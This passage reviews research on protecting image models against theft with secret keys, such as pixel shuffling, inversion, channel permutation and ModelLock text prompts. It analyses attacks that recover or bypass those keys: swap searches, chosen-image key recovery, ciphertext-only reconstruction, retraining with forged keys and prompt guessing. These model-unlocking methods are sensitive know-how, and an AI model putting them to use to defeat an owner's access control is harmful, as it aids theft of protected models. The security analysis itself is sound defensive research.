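MaungMaung and Kiya attribute the better ImageNet results to the larger images. Image size can't be the full explanation, because CIFAR-100 images are as small as CIFAR-10 images, and inversion at M = 8 held accuracy with wrong keys to 1.80% on CIFAR-100. Inversion failed on that dataset only at M = 16, where accuracy with wrong keys averaged 48.17%.

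On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the right key falls from 95.32% to 93.41% and 91.54% as the tiles grow, then rises to 92.68% at M = 16, where the protection is weakest. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. A network of this type applies the same small filters across the whole image. With small tiles, each filter has to handle only a few arrangements of inverted and normal values, and can specialise in them. With large tiles it has to handle hundreds, and it may be easier to learn features that work whichever values are inverted. Those features would also work with other keys, which would weaken the protection. This explanation is inferred from the accuracy figures, and it doesn't account for why ImageNet models kept their protection at M = 16.

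A test with nearly correct keys fits the same explanation. Changing one bit of the inversion key on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by 9.68 points at M = 4 but by only 0.11 points at M = 8, where the key has four times as many bits.

### Choosing a block size

For shuffling, a larger tile gives more keys and lower unauthorised accuracy, but it also lowers accuracy for authorised users. Between M = 2 and M = 16, their accuracy falls by 17.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.97 points on ImageNet. Ranke and colleagues found the same difference between the transformations when they trained a 34-layer network on photographs of 15 kinds of animal: shuffling reduced accuracy more as the tiles grew, while inversion mostly did not.

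The filters also explain this. A ResNet's small filters cross tile borders and depend on neighbouring values being related, and a shuffle over a larger area leaves fewer such relations. A network that read exactly one tile at a time, as some vision transformers do, could compensate for any shuffle by reordering its weights.

Combining transformations can ease the trade-off between accuracy and protection. Shuffling and inversion together at M = 4 use 251 bits of keys and limit unauthorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 12%, while authorised accuracy is 0.21 points lower than with shuffling alone. Adding FFX reduces accuracy with a wrong key to 10.60%, but accuracy with the right key is then only 90.50%. MaungMaung and Kiya recommend inversion or a combination with small blocks when accuracy matters most, and shuffling or a combination with larger blocks when protection matters most. They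 chose M = 4 for their attack experiments.

Their ImageNet results support using inversion at M = 8, a setting they did not single out. Its keys total 192 bits, and it lowers authorised users' accuracy by 1.87 points, while accuracy is 0.26% with wrong keys and 0.12% on raw images. On CIFAR-10, the same setting gives a thief 79.51% accuracy. An owner therefore has to measure unauthorised accuracy on the finished model, since neither the size of the key nor success on another dataset guarantees that it will be low.

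The number of wrong keys tested in that measurement also matters. In the first paper, AprilPyone and Kiya reported 25.84% for "an incorrect key" with shuffling at M = 2. The later average over 1,000 keys, on a newly trained model, was more than ten percentage points higher.

### Shuffling inside the network

To get a large key space without losing accuracy, AprilPyone and Kiya moved the shuffle from the image to a feature map, the output of one of the network's layers. A feature map is a stack of grids, called channels, each recording where in the image one filter responded. An image has three channels, but the feature maps of ResNet-18 have between 64 and 512. A 2 × 2 tile spanning all the channels contains at least 64 × 2 × 2 = 256 values, and the key determines which of at least 256! possible orders they take.

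The owner inserts the shuffle at one point in the network, where it rearranges a feature map, and trains the model with it in place. According to Maung Maung, only shuffling is suitable for feature maps, because it moves values without changing them. Inversion and FFX require whole numbers from 0 to 255, which a feature map doesn't contain.

The researchers tested five positions on CIFAR-10 with M = 2, using 100 random wrong keys for each.

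| Position of the shuffle | Key space | Right key | Wrong key | Shuffle left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 256! (1,684 bits) | 94.83% | 10.74% | 9.94% |
| After layer group 1 | 256! (1,684 bits) | 95.38% | 9.64% | 10.08% |
| After layer group 2 | 512! (3,875 bits) | 95.16% | 10.64% | 6.55% |
| After layer group 3 | 1024! (8,769 bits) | 95.39% | 10.16% | 10.22% |
| After layer group 4 | 2048! (19,580 bits) | 95.21% | 11.36% | 1.30% |

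With the right key, every feature-map version comes within 0.62 percentage points of the unprotected model's accuracy, and accuracy with wrong keys is no better than guessing on average. Both results are better than those from shuffling the input at M = 4, which gave 92.58% with the right key and about 20% with wrong ones.

The growing key space is less useful than it looks. Blind search is already hopeless at 1,684 bits, and the last two positions, which have the most keys, were the easiest to attack by improving a key step by step. The 1.30% accuracy in the last row is also a concern, because accuracy so far below guessing can reveal information, as in Chen and Wu's models.

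### Why segmentation needed it

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or background, to every pixel in an image. MaungMaung and Kiva had warned that their input transformations might not suit this task. *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps* (Ito, AprilPyone and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on VOC2012, a collection of photographs with a correct class for each pixel.

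They measured mean intersection over union. For one class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The average over all classes is the score, with 100 for a perfect result. An unprotected model of the DeepLabv3 design scored 65.77. With shuffled inputs, the scores were:

| Block size M | Right key | Raw images |
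|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.76 | 62.88 |
| 2 | 59.74 | 56.67 |
| 4 | 50.82 | 51.96 |
| 8 | 37.70 | 35.95 |
| 16 | 20.91 | 15.83 |
| 32 | 11.14 | 5.58 |

No block size both protects the segmentation model and keeps it usable. With small blocks, the model scores almost the same with and without the key, and with large blocks it is useless to everyone. At M = 4, a thief using raw images gets slightly better results than a user with the key. Shuffling hides where in a block each value came from, which matters for segmentation because the model has to place object borders to the pixel. A classifier can tolerate this loss because it gives one answer for the whole image. The main part of the network had also been pre-trained on ordinary photographs, which may have helped it keep working on raw images.

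Ito and colleagues solved the problem by reordering only the channels of a feature map:

x′(j, p, q) = x(β(j), p, q)

Here j is the channel, p and q give the position in the grid, and the key β lists the channels in random order. This is shuffling with M = 1, so each value keeps its position and only its channel can change. An input image with three channels would allow only 3! = 6 keys, but a feature map with 256 channels allows 256!.

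With the permutation at the best of six positions, DeepLabv3 scored 65.15 with the right key and 3.49 without the permutation, averaged over ten training runs. In the example the researchers show, the model without the key labelled everything as background. Other positions worked much less well, and one reduced the score with the right key to 38.72. The researchers attribute these weaker results to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A convolutional layer can learn to compensate for reordered channels, but a residual connection on either side adds values from channels that no longer match.

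Ranke and colleagues also trained networks to estimate how far an image had been rotated, and found that transformations with similar classification accuracy could give very different results on this task. An owner therefore can't assume that a setting that works for classification will work for other tasks.

### Where the key has to be

When the key acts on the input, one person can hold the key while another runs the model. AprilPyone and Kiya described two arrangements for their defence. The provider can keep the key with the model, as in a self-driving car, or the user can supply it with each request, as in an online image service. A user could also transform the images with the key first and send only the results, so the server would never have the key.

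Sending processed images over a network hides the key from the server but exposes the images to anyone who can record the traffic. This conflicts with a condition in Maung Maung's thesis. An attacker may be able to recover the key from processed images, so Maung Maung assumes that the images stay secret and advises treating the transformation as an internal step whose output nobody saves.

Shuffling inside the network removes this exposure, since only raw images go in and only answers come out. But the machine running the network must then have the key in memory for every prediction, so anyone who copies that memory gets both the weights and the key. The owner could run the first layers and the shuffle on a separate, better protected machine and send the shuffled feature map to the main one. This would expose processed data again, and a 64-channel map at full resolution has about 21 times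 as many values as the original colour image.

Ito and colleagues cite as an advantage that an attacker can't tell from the weights which feature map the owner shuffled. By Kerckhoffs's principle, this deserves little credit. They tested six positions, so an attacker who knew the method would have few to try, and the program that runs the model has to apply the shuffle at the chosen position, which could reveal it.

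If channels are reordered and the next layer is an ordinary convolution with no shortcut around it, anyone with the key can rearrange that layer's weights once to match the original channel order. The model then gives exactly the same answers on raw images without the key. Ito and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the mathematics. A dishonest user could pass on the altered model as an ordinary model file, and the recipient would not know there had been a key.

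## Recovering or removing the key of a stolen model

Someone who has the key can sometimes build it into the weights and pass the result on as an ordinary model. A thief without the key must either find one that works or retrain the model until it no longer needs one. MaungMaung and Kiya tested both approaches on their CIFAR-10 models with 4 × 4 tiles, where the key has to cover the 48 values in each tile. They assumed that the thief had only the weights and some labelled images. Seeing processed images would make the key much easier to recover.

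### Searching for the key by swaps

The search starts with a random key and a batch of labelled images. The thief transforms the images with this key, runs the stolen model on them and measures its accuracy. The thief then swaps the first two entries of the key and measures the accuracy again, keeping the swap if accuracy has risen and undoing it otherwise. The thief tests each of the 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs of positions once in this way. For a combined transformation, the thief tests every pair in each list that makes up the key.

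| Transformation | CIFAR-10: no key | CIFAR-10: key found by search | CIFAR-100: key found by search | Cost of one small error in the right key (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 27.77% | 25.66% | 10.20% | 1.79 points |
| Inversion | 12.17% | 37.44% | 8.78% | 9.68 points |
| FFX | 37.06% | 80.97% | 49.18% | 5.17 points |
| Shuffling + inversion | 12.35% | 14.53% | 2.78% | 3.80 points |
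| Shuffling + FFX | 20.75% | 15.04% | 2.36% | 5.15 points |
| All three | 13.10% | 11.00% | 1.47% | 5.65 points |

FFX failed badly, with the search bringing the thief's accuracy to within about 11 points of the 92.29% that authorised users get. MaungMaung and Kiya attribute this to the network's reliance on the positions that FFX leaves unencrypted. The thief only has to find those positions, and each correct guess restores a value the network can use. The FFX password adds no protection, because the model works about as well with any password. With shuffling or inversion, every value still carries some information, which MaungMaung and Kiya believe makes it harder to tell whether a change to the key improved it.

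The last column of the table shows how far accuracy falls after swapping two entries in the correct shuffling key, or flipping one bit in the correct inversion or FFX key. A shuffling key with two swapped entries still gives 90.79% accuracy, which most thieves would accept.

When a small error in the key causes a large loss of accuracy, a nearly right key is less useful to a thief, but the search for the right key gets a clearer signal. In a batch of 128 images, one wrong inversion bit reduces the number of correct answers by about twelve, while one wrong swap in a shuffling key reduces it by about two, a drop that chance could easily hide. This may be why the search roughly tripled the accuracy of a random inversion key but added only about five points to that of a random shuffling key.

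### How strong is a one-pass search?

Against shuffling, the key found by the search gave 25.66% accuracy, less than the 27.77% a thief would have had by feeding in raw images. The search also did worse than raw images against two of the three combined transformations. This search failed in those cases, but the results are little evidence of what a better one could do.

The search failed because accuracy doesn't rise reliably with each correct entry when most of the key is still wrong. The number of swaps was sufficient. If accuracy rose every time one more entry was correct, a single pass through the pairs would recover the whole key, because trying position 1 against all the others would put the right entry there, and so on for each later position. More images, or a finer measure than the count of right answers, would make the signal clearer. AprilPyone and Kiya's first paper on the scheme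 suggested one such measure when it warned that a thief might improve a key by watching the loss, which changes a little with every change to the key, even when no answer changes.

For inversion, the search has a more basic fault, which is that swapping two bits of a key never changes how many of them are 1. It can reach the right key only if its random starting key has the right number of 1s. For two random 48-bit keys, the numbers match only about 8% of the time and differ by about four on average. Even a perfect search by swaps would usually leave several positions wrong, losing up to ten points for each. Flipping one bit at a time would avoid this and need 48 tests per pass instead of 1,128. Swaps made more sense in the researchers' earlier defence against adversarial examples, whose keys always inverted exactly half the positions.

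In that earlier work, AprilPyone and Kiya ran the swap search for ten passes on 128 images. They judged each key by how often adversarial examples made with it fooled the model. For inversion, the examples succeeded 77.76% of the time with the key from the search and 3.82% with the best key from random guessing. For shuffling, the search did no better than guessing (3.70% against 4.45%). This is the best evidence that shuffling resists a swap search guided by accuracy.

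The success rate for FFX was only 3.27%, and AprilPyone and Kiya counted FFX as resistant to the search, but the 80.97% in the table suggests otherwise. An adversarial example relies on a very small change, which FFX can turn into a large one, so the example may fail even when the thief has most of the key. The success rate of adversarial examples was a suitable measure for AprilPyone and Kiya's defence, but it does not show how much of an FFX key a search can find.

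They also tested an attacker who doesn't have the weights and can only query the model, up to 20,000 times. This attacker tries random keys on a single image and stops at the first key that gives the right answer. But a random wrong key gives the right answer 12% to 20% of the time on these models, so the search usually ends after fewer than ten guesses with a key that is hardly better than random. The attack's low success rate is therefore very weak evidence that the scheme is secure.

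A thief with the weights doesn't have to guess at all. Write the 48 values of a tile as a vector x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any shuffle, any inversion and any combination of the two then has the form

x′ = Ax + b

where each row of the matrix A has a single entry of 1 or −1, and b is 1 at the inverted positions and 0 elsewhere. The thief can put this calculation in front of the stolen network as an extra layer, freeze the stolen weights, and train only the 48 × 48 + 48 = 2,352 numbers in A and b on labelled images. Ordinary training would work out how to change all of them at once, and the thief could round the result to the nearest valid key or use it as it is. MaungMaung and Kiya did not try this, so nobody can tell from their results whether it would succeed. Training might settle on a poor solution, as the swap search did. But it is an obvious attack for anyone who has trained a network,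 and an owner should test it before relying on the size of the key space.

MaungMaung and Kiya also argued that their scheme resists key estimation better than passports, a rival method that adds special layers to the network. On CIFAR-10, reverse-engineered passports gave 70% accuracy, while an inversion key for their scheme, found by search, gave 37.44%. The two figures come from different attacks, so the difference may be due as much to the strength of the attacks as to the strength of the schemes.

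### One chosen tile reveals the whole key

An attacker who can have an image of their choosing transformed with the key can recover the key without a search, labels or the model. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (Chang and Case, 2020) showed this for a scheme that Masayuki Tanaka proposed in 2018 to keep pictures private. Like the combined transformation of MaungMaung and Kiya, Tanaka's scheme shuffles and inverts the values in each 4 × 4 tile, with the same key for every tile and every image.

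The attacker fills a tile with 48 different values, all below 128. The simplest choice is 0 in position 1, 1 in position 2, and so on up to 47 in position 48. Inversion turns a value v into 255 − v, which is at least 128, so the attacker can tell that any output value of 128 or more was inverted. After undoing the inversion, the attacker knows where each value started. For example, if position 30 of the processed tile contains 249, the key inverted that value, which was originally 255 − 249 = 6. The 6 started in position 7, so the key moves position 7 to position 30. The attacker recovers the rest of the key from the other 47 values in the same way.

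A colour pixel needs three different values, and 128 are available, so Chang and Case calculate that one test image can cover a tile of up to 42 pixels, while a 4 × 4 tile has only 16. Larger tiles don't help the owner much. At M = 16, a tile has 768 positions, too many for 128 different values, but the attacker can put two test tiles side by side in one image. Each position is then labelled by a pair of values, which allows 128 × 128 = 16,384 different labels. One test tile is enough to reveal the 251-bit key at M = 4, and an image with two would reveal the 7,027-bit key at M = 16.

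Cryptographers had worked out the general rule years earlier. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, studied ciphers that only move values around. If a picture has P positions and each can hold L different values, then n pictures give every position a label of n values, and there are Lⁿ possible labels. The attacker needs at least as many labels as positions, so the number of pairs required is about

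n = log P / log L, rounded up

For a tile with 48 positions and 256 possible values, this number is one. Extra structure in the shuffle doesn't necessarily make the attack harder. *Cracking a hierarchical chaotic image encryption algorithm based on permutation* (2015) examined a cipher that shuffles large blocks and then the pixels within them, and found that this hierarchy made the test images easier to construct.

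Li and Lo's rule also covers attackers who can't choose the images and have only recorded some ordinary ones. They tested this on a cipher that shuffles all 524,288 bits of a 256 × 256 greyscale picture, for which the rule gives about 20 pairs. With that many, they recovered only 35.8% of the pixels exactly, but most of the picture was recognisable, partly because a misplaced pixel in a photograph often has nearly the right value. A protected model is much easier to attack, because one 32 × 32 image contains 64 tiles all shuffled the same way, so a single recorded pair provides 64 examples. Flat areas such as sky help little because their values are all alike, but an ordinary photograph with some detail should be enough to identify most of the 48 positions, and a second should settle the rest.

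Kiya and colleagues answer that chosen images need not be a danger in this kind of encryption because, unlike in public-key cryptography, the owner never has to publish the key. But the attacker in these examples doesn't have the key. They only need access to something that applies it, such as an app that processes the user's photographs before sending them to the model, and a way to read its output. An authorised user has that access by definition.

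Kiya and colleagues also recommend a different key for each image, which defeats the comparison of pairs. *Tilewise Domain-Separated Selective Encryption for Remote Sensing Imagery under Chosen-Plaintext Attacks* (Sun, Wu and Su, 2026) uses a different key for every tile of every satellite picture. It computes each key from a master secret, the tile's position and a public number that is new for each image. Sun, Wu and Su trained small models to reconstruct tiles and tested whether what the models learned in one place worked in another. Separate tile keys made this transfer harder for a linear model, but the results for new images were mixed.

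Neither remedy suits a protected model. If each tile has its own key but the keys stay the same from image to image, the attacker only has to fill every tile of the test image instead of one. By Li and Lo's rule, an attacker could use two chosen images to recover any fixed shuffle and inversion of all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, even if the shuffle moved values between tiles. A new key for each image would stop the attack, but a protected model works properly with only one key.

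### Processed images without the originals

Some attackers see only transformed images, for instance by recording what a user sends to a server. These images can be enough to recover the key, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. A transformation that treats every tile alike preserves these relations in a new arrangement.

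Across thousands of raw tiles, the values in any two positions tend to be high together and low together. If the key inverts one of the two, one will tend to be high when the other is low. An attacker can therefore compare every position with the first and sort all 48 into two groups, those that rise and fall with it and those that do the opposite. The key inverts one of these groups, so the attacker only has to try two possibilities for the 48-bit key.

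Shuffling takes more work to reverse. Positions that were neighbours in the raw tile will have the most similar values, so the attacker can look for the layout in which similarity falls steadily with distance. From these statistics, the attacker can't easily distinguish a tile from its mirror image or a rotated copy, and may not be able to identify which colour is which. That leaves at most 48 versions (8 orientations × 6 colour orders), or 96 with inversion, and the attacker can try them all on the stolen model. A few mistakes in the layout would matter little, since a nearly correct key works nearly as well as the correct one. MaungMaung and Kiya did not test this attack, but their measurements support it. They found that neighbouring pixels in a shuffled picture of a dog were still correlated much as in the original, and gave this as a reason the network can learn from processed images.

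The published attacks aim to recover private pictures, with mixed success. Chang and Case presented no attack on Tanaka's scheme that works from processed images alone. They presented two such attacks on another scheme, which inverts colour values and swaps the colours within each pixel but leaves every pixel in place. The first attack gives all values the same leading bit, which undoes most inversions relative to their neighbours and makes the outlines of objects reappear. The second tries all 48 combinations of inversion and colour order for each pixel in turn and keeps the one closest to a neighbour it has already decoded. Some later papers credit Chang and Case with breaking both schemes from processed images alone.

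Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020), in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*, did break Tanaka's scheme without matching pairs. They trained one network to turn processed images into pictures and a second to tell the results from real photographs, using different photographs for the two. The first network improved until its pictures looked real. They scored the results by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures:

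| Scheme | Leading-bit attack | Networks trained without pairs | Network trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka's, one key for all tiles | 0.1079 | 0.7152 | 0.9147 |
| Pixel by pixel, one key for all images | 0.4646 | 0.2688 | 0.1715 |
| Pixel by pixel, new key for each image | 0.4628 | 0.1527 | 0.0425 |

Tanaka's scheme did best against the leading-bit attack and worst against the trained networks, because its repeated use of one key gives a network thousands of examples of the same rearrangement to learn from. A reconstructed picture also helps a thief with a protected model recover the key, since the picture and its processed version approximate a pair of original and processed images.

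Defenders have responded mainly by removing the repetition. Kiya and colleagues rate three schemes as robust against all three attacks. Two of them also move the tiles around the image, and the third has no key and uses a trained network to disguise each picture. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) argues that a separate key for each image resists the latest attacks better than one shared key. The table partly supports this, but a new key made no difference to the leading-bit attack, which uses only the image being attacked. Kiya and colleagues rate accuracy as medium for one of the tile-moving schemes and low for the other. They rate it as high for the scheme with the trained network, but that scheme's images can't be used to train a model.

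Attackers have since made progress against scrambled tiles too. In *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) used image generators to recover features such as hair colour and glasses from scrambled photographs of faces. They noticed that pictures encrypted with different keys differ little as measured by CLIP, a model of image similarity, so an attacker can make training examples with any key. Their attack worked poorly on Tanaka's scheme. It also isn't much use against a protected model, because recovering hair colour doesn't show where the pixels went, and a method that works for every key can't identify the right one.

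Kashyap and Ali (2026), in *GAN-Invert*, trained a network on pairs of original and protected faces and recovered the originals from ten privacy methods, including one that shuffles pixels. They also report that an earlier attack, Master-Key GAN, recovered identifying features from both Tanaka's scheme and scrambled tiles. They conclude that privacy methods should be based on cryptography or information theory instead of limited distortion. Some newer schemes still face much weaker tests. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025), which encrypts medical images, tests its scheme against the two attacks that Chang and Case devised for the pixel-by-pixel scheme.

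### Retraining with a forged key

A thief with labelled images can retrain the model to work with a new key instead of recovering the original. MaungMaung and Kiya chose a random forged key, processed a small part of the training set with it, and retrained the stolen CIFAR-10 models for 30 passes.

| Transformation | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | Original key, before the attack |
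|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 12.69% | 38.33% | 46.73% | 86.31% | 92.58% |
| Inversion | 10.57% | 37.25% | 47.41% | 87.06% | 93.41% |
| FFX | 10.15% | 32.30% | 40.52% | 86.04% | 92.29% |
| Shuffling + inversion | 14.03% | 37.50% | 46.36% | 85.37% | 92.37% |
| Shuffling + FFX | 12.54% | 46.28% | 55.11% | 83.74% | 90.71% |
| All three | 11.15% | 39.59% | 48.13% | 83.27% | 90.50% |

The paper takes the gap between the last two columns as evidence of robustness, but judging that gap requires a model trained from scratch on the same images. The paper reports no such model for these small sets, and its only unprotected CIFAR-10 model was trained on all 50,000 images.

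The table gives some indication of how much the stolen weights helped. With 10,000 images, every transformation ends between 6.2 and 7.3 points below its accuracy with the original key, whether the key is 48 bits or much longer, so this gap may come mostly from having a fifth of the data. With 1,000 images, shuffling combined with FFX stands out at 55.11%. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100, where the combination reached 29.83% and shuffling alone 12.30%. There is no obvious reason why a fresh model would learn doubly altered images faster than shuffled ones, so the stolen weights probably did help in this case. If so, a combination that resisted the key search well was among the easiest to retrain.

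The low accuracy after retraining on 100 images is due more to the attack than to the protection. Before any retraining, the shuffling model had 20.23% accuracy with a random wrong key and 27.77% on raw images. Retraining lowered this to 12.69%, so the thief would have done better not to retrain. Too little training may be part of the reason. If the researchers kept the batches of 128 images that they used elsewhere, 100 images make one batch, and 30 passes change the weights only 30 times, compared with about 2,400 times for 10,000 images and about 78,000 times in the original training. The columns therefore differ in the amount of training as well as the amount of data. A patient thief would train for longer, in smaller steps, and might start with the best key from a search instead of a random one.

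The block size seems to matter little here. In their first paper, AprilPyone and Kiya retrained shuffling models on 1,000 images and got accuracies of 46.45% with M = 2, 45.46% with M = 4 and 40.22% with M = 8. The key space grows from 29 bits with M = 2 to 1,184 bits with M = 8, but a thief who replaces the key doesn't have to search it.

### Moving the model to a new task

People often copy a model to adapt it to their own task, so MaungMaung and Kiya also retrained protected CIFAR-100 models to classify CIFAR-10 images without a key. In one version, they froze the network except for its last layer, which turns the earlier layers' features into an answer. In the other, they retrained the whole network for 25 passes over the training data.

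| Stolen model | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72.85% | 90.60% |
| Shuffling | 44.14% | 83.46% |
| Inversion | 36.70% | 83.52% |
| FFX | 52.29% | 86.18% |
| Shuffling + inversion | 37.67% | 82.40% |
| Shuffling + FFX | 37.00% | 79.67% |
| All three | 26.47% | 71.10% |

The first column shows how useful the frozen features are on raw images. Protection makes them considerably less useful, but even with all three transformations they give more than twice the accuracy of guessing. Retraining the whole network removes most of the difference for single transformations, which end 4 to 7 points below the unprotected model. Only the triple combination keeps a large gap (19.5 points), and it lowers accuracy for authorised CIFAR-100 users by more than nine points.

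The thief in this experiment had little reason to steal a model. MaungMaung and Kiya do not mention reducing the CIFAR-10 training set for the experiment, and a new model trained on the full set reaches 95.45%, higher than any stolen model in the table, protected or not. Theft could still save computing time, since the new model was trained for 200 passes and the stolen ones for 25, but measuring that saving would require training a new model for 25 passes too. Stolen weights are most useful to someone with only a few hundred labelled images for the new task, and the paper has no results for that case.

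## A text prompt as the key, and the cost of transforming inputs

The keys described so far are random patterns, small networks or lists of numbers. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead used a short English instruction, such as "with oil pastel". An image-editing model alters every picture according to the instruction, and the protected model is accurate only on pictures altered that way. They designed the method for owners who fine-tune a public model on private pictures, often on a rented cloud platform that might leak the fine-tuned model.

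### Training on edited pictures

The editor is InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model. Diffusion models produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. InstructPix2Pix does this under the guidance of an existing picture and a written instruction. The owner then blends its output with the original:

t(x, K) = (1 − γ) · x + γ · G(x, prompt)

Here G is the editor, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the edited picture in the blend. Gao and colleagues ran the editor for only five steps, which left some edits almost invisible.

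The owner edits 95% of the training pictures and keeps their correct labels, then leaves the other 5% unedited and gives them a wrong label. The wrong label is an extra class that no real picture belongs to if the model is a classifier, or a black rectangle in the middle of the picture if the model outlines objects. The owner then fine-tunes the model on both sets with an ordinary loss.

Much of the protection seems to come from the mislabelled 5%. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on raw pictures rose quickly once the edited share passed about 95%, because too few mislabelled pictures remained. The network probably learns to detect whether pictures have been through the editor and assigns the extra class to those that have not, since an edit that people can barely see would not by itself stop a network from recognising a cat.

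### What has to stay secret

To process a picture, a user needs the prompt, the exact editing model and its settings. In the main experiments, the settings were five steps, a strength of 4.5 for the instruction and 1.5 for the original picture, and the blending share γ. Gao and colleagues say that the protected model can't be unlocked without all three.

By Kerckhoffs's principle, an owner who uses a public editor with common settings should count only the prompt as secret. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend adding a LoRA (a small file of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves) to the editor, and suggest downloading one from a public collection. The only added secret is then which file the owner chose, so a collection of 100,000 files would add at most 17 bits to the key. A LoRA that the owner trained privately would be much harder to find.

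The owner must also preserve the editor, because authorised users will still need the old version if the publisher replaces it. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) lists dependence on the editing pipeline as what distinguishes ModelLock from schemes that act inside the network.

### Accuracy with and without the prompt

The table gives results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The style prompt was "with oil pastel" and the object prompt was "with baseball in the background".

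| Dataset | Unprotected | Style prompt: right key | Style prompt: raw | Object prompt: right key | Object prompt: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 91.79% | 90.29% | 0.32% | 89.52% | 3.37% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 92.97% | 92.12% | 15.07% | 91.80% | 37.97% |
| Food-101 | 92.32% | 89.32% | 0.16% | 89.51% | 0.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.83% | 98.02% | 0.00% | 97.65% | 0.00% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 98.40% | 97.76% | 0.89% | 97.65% | 4.06% |

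Across these datasets and four pre-trained networks, the style prompt reduced authorised users' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and accuracy on raw pictures was 3.0%. With the object prompt, the reduction was 1.8 points and accuracy on raw pictures was 9.0%.

The 0.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because the model answers with the extra class, which always counts as wrong. A thief with the weights can delete that class and take the most probable of the ten real ones. The loss doesn't prevent the right class from ranking second, so the thief's accuracy could be much higher than the table suggests. Yan measured accuracy for a scheme with a similar "reject" class both with that class included and among the real classes alone, and the same measure would be useful here. Yan also found that the scheme failed against an attacker with the weights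 and a little labelled data. Gao and colleagues attacked ModelLock only by guessing prompts and did not test retraining.

Chest X-rays were harder to protect. The model detects 14 diseases, and its score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with a disease above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The transformer scored 0.840 without protection. With protection, it scored 0.827 with the key but still scored 0.702 on raw X-rays, well above guessing. One possible reason is that the model predicts each disease separately, so it has no single answer to redirect to an extra class.

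The model had to find and outline objects in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Its outline score fell from 0.386 to 0.335 with the key and to 0.005 without it. Shuffling input pixels had failed in segmentation tests by Ito and colleagues because it moved object borders. An edit leaves most borders in place, though authorised users still lost about an eighth of the score.

### Guessing a prompt

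Prompts that people choose for their meaning come from a much smaller set than random keys. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to suggest 20 styles and 50 objects. An attacker could ask the same model for suggestions, and a key chosen from 70 prompts has only about 6 bits of entropy.

A string of random characters is much harder to guess, since 13 keyboard characters give about 85 bits. But when the instruction is meaningless, the editor changes the picture very little. On the Pets dataset, the transformer had 58.60% accuracy on raw pictures when the key was a 13-character string, compared with 15.07% when it was the style prompt. The random string therefore gave much weaker protection, because a thief could get useful answers without the key.

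Attackers don't need the exact prompt. Gao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the public editor and its settings and had obtained a few edited pictures. They showed these pictures to GPT-4V, asked it to suggest prompts and tried five on a protected Pets model. The suggested prompts gave accuracies of 60.53% to 79.31%, averaging 68.48%. When the owner had added a LoRA that the attacker didn't have, the average fell to 37.19%, but the best of the five prompts still reached 78.79%. Gao and colleagues count the lower average as robustness, but an attacker with some labelled pictures would test the prompts and use the best one.

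ModelLock's training attaches wrong labels to raw pictures but not to pictures edited with other prompts, so the network can learn to accept almost any edited picture. Chen and Wu's 2018 scheme accepted wrong patterns, possibly for the same reason. An owner could also attach wrong labels to some pictures edited with other prompts, much as Chen later penalised correct answers with wrong keys.

Gao and colleagues argue that the number of possible texts makes the prompt hard to recover unless the attacker has pairs of raw and edited pictures. They also call for tests of stronger attacks that improve a prompt step by step. An attacker who has such pairs might not need the prompt and could instead train a network to imitate the edit.

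A much simpler transformation protected the Pets model better. Gao and colleagues blended the same picture of Hello Kitty into every image at 20% strength. Accuracy was 5.42% on raw images and 91.39% on images with the pattern, less than a percentage point below the accuracy with the style prompt. They correctly object that anyone who sees a few processed images will notice the pattern, but their own attack using a few leaked images also worked well against the prompt.

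### The work added to each prediction

Shuffling adds very little work. MaungMaung and Kiya call the overhead negligible but report no measured time. A rough estimate supports them. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image, a common size for ImageNet models, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the program copies each one to the position given by the key. At four bytes per value, the program reads and writes 1.2 million bytes in total, which takes about 0.12 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second, a modest speed for a laptop.

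The classifier does far more computation than the shuffle. A single layer of ResNet-50, the 50-layer network they used for ImageNet, can take 56 × 56 × 64 × 64 × 9, or about 116 million, multiplications, which is 768 for every value the shuffle moves. The whole network needs about 4 billion multiplications, or roughly 27,000 per value.

Adding a stored pattern takes one addition per value, so it should need about as little computation as shuffling. The small generator network of 2018 needs more. Its colour version uses 4,992 multiplications per pixel, or about 250 million for a 224 × 224 image, which is 6% of ResNet-50's computation. On CIFAR-10, the same module added an eighth to the computation of the much smaller ResNet-20, so the relative overhead depends heavily on the classifier.

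A diffusion edit can take longer than the prediction. Gao and colleagues say five steps keep the method efficient, but they give no running time. NVIDIA timed its own version of InstructPix2Pix on one A100, a data-centre processor. Editing a 256 × 256 picture in 100 steps took 3.6 seconds, or 1.0 second with NVIDIA's optimised software. Dividing by 20 gives 0.18 and 0.05 seconds for five steps. The real times would be somewhat longer, because using fewer steps doesn't shorten the time needed to read the prompt and produce the final image.

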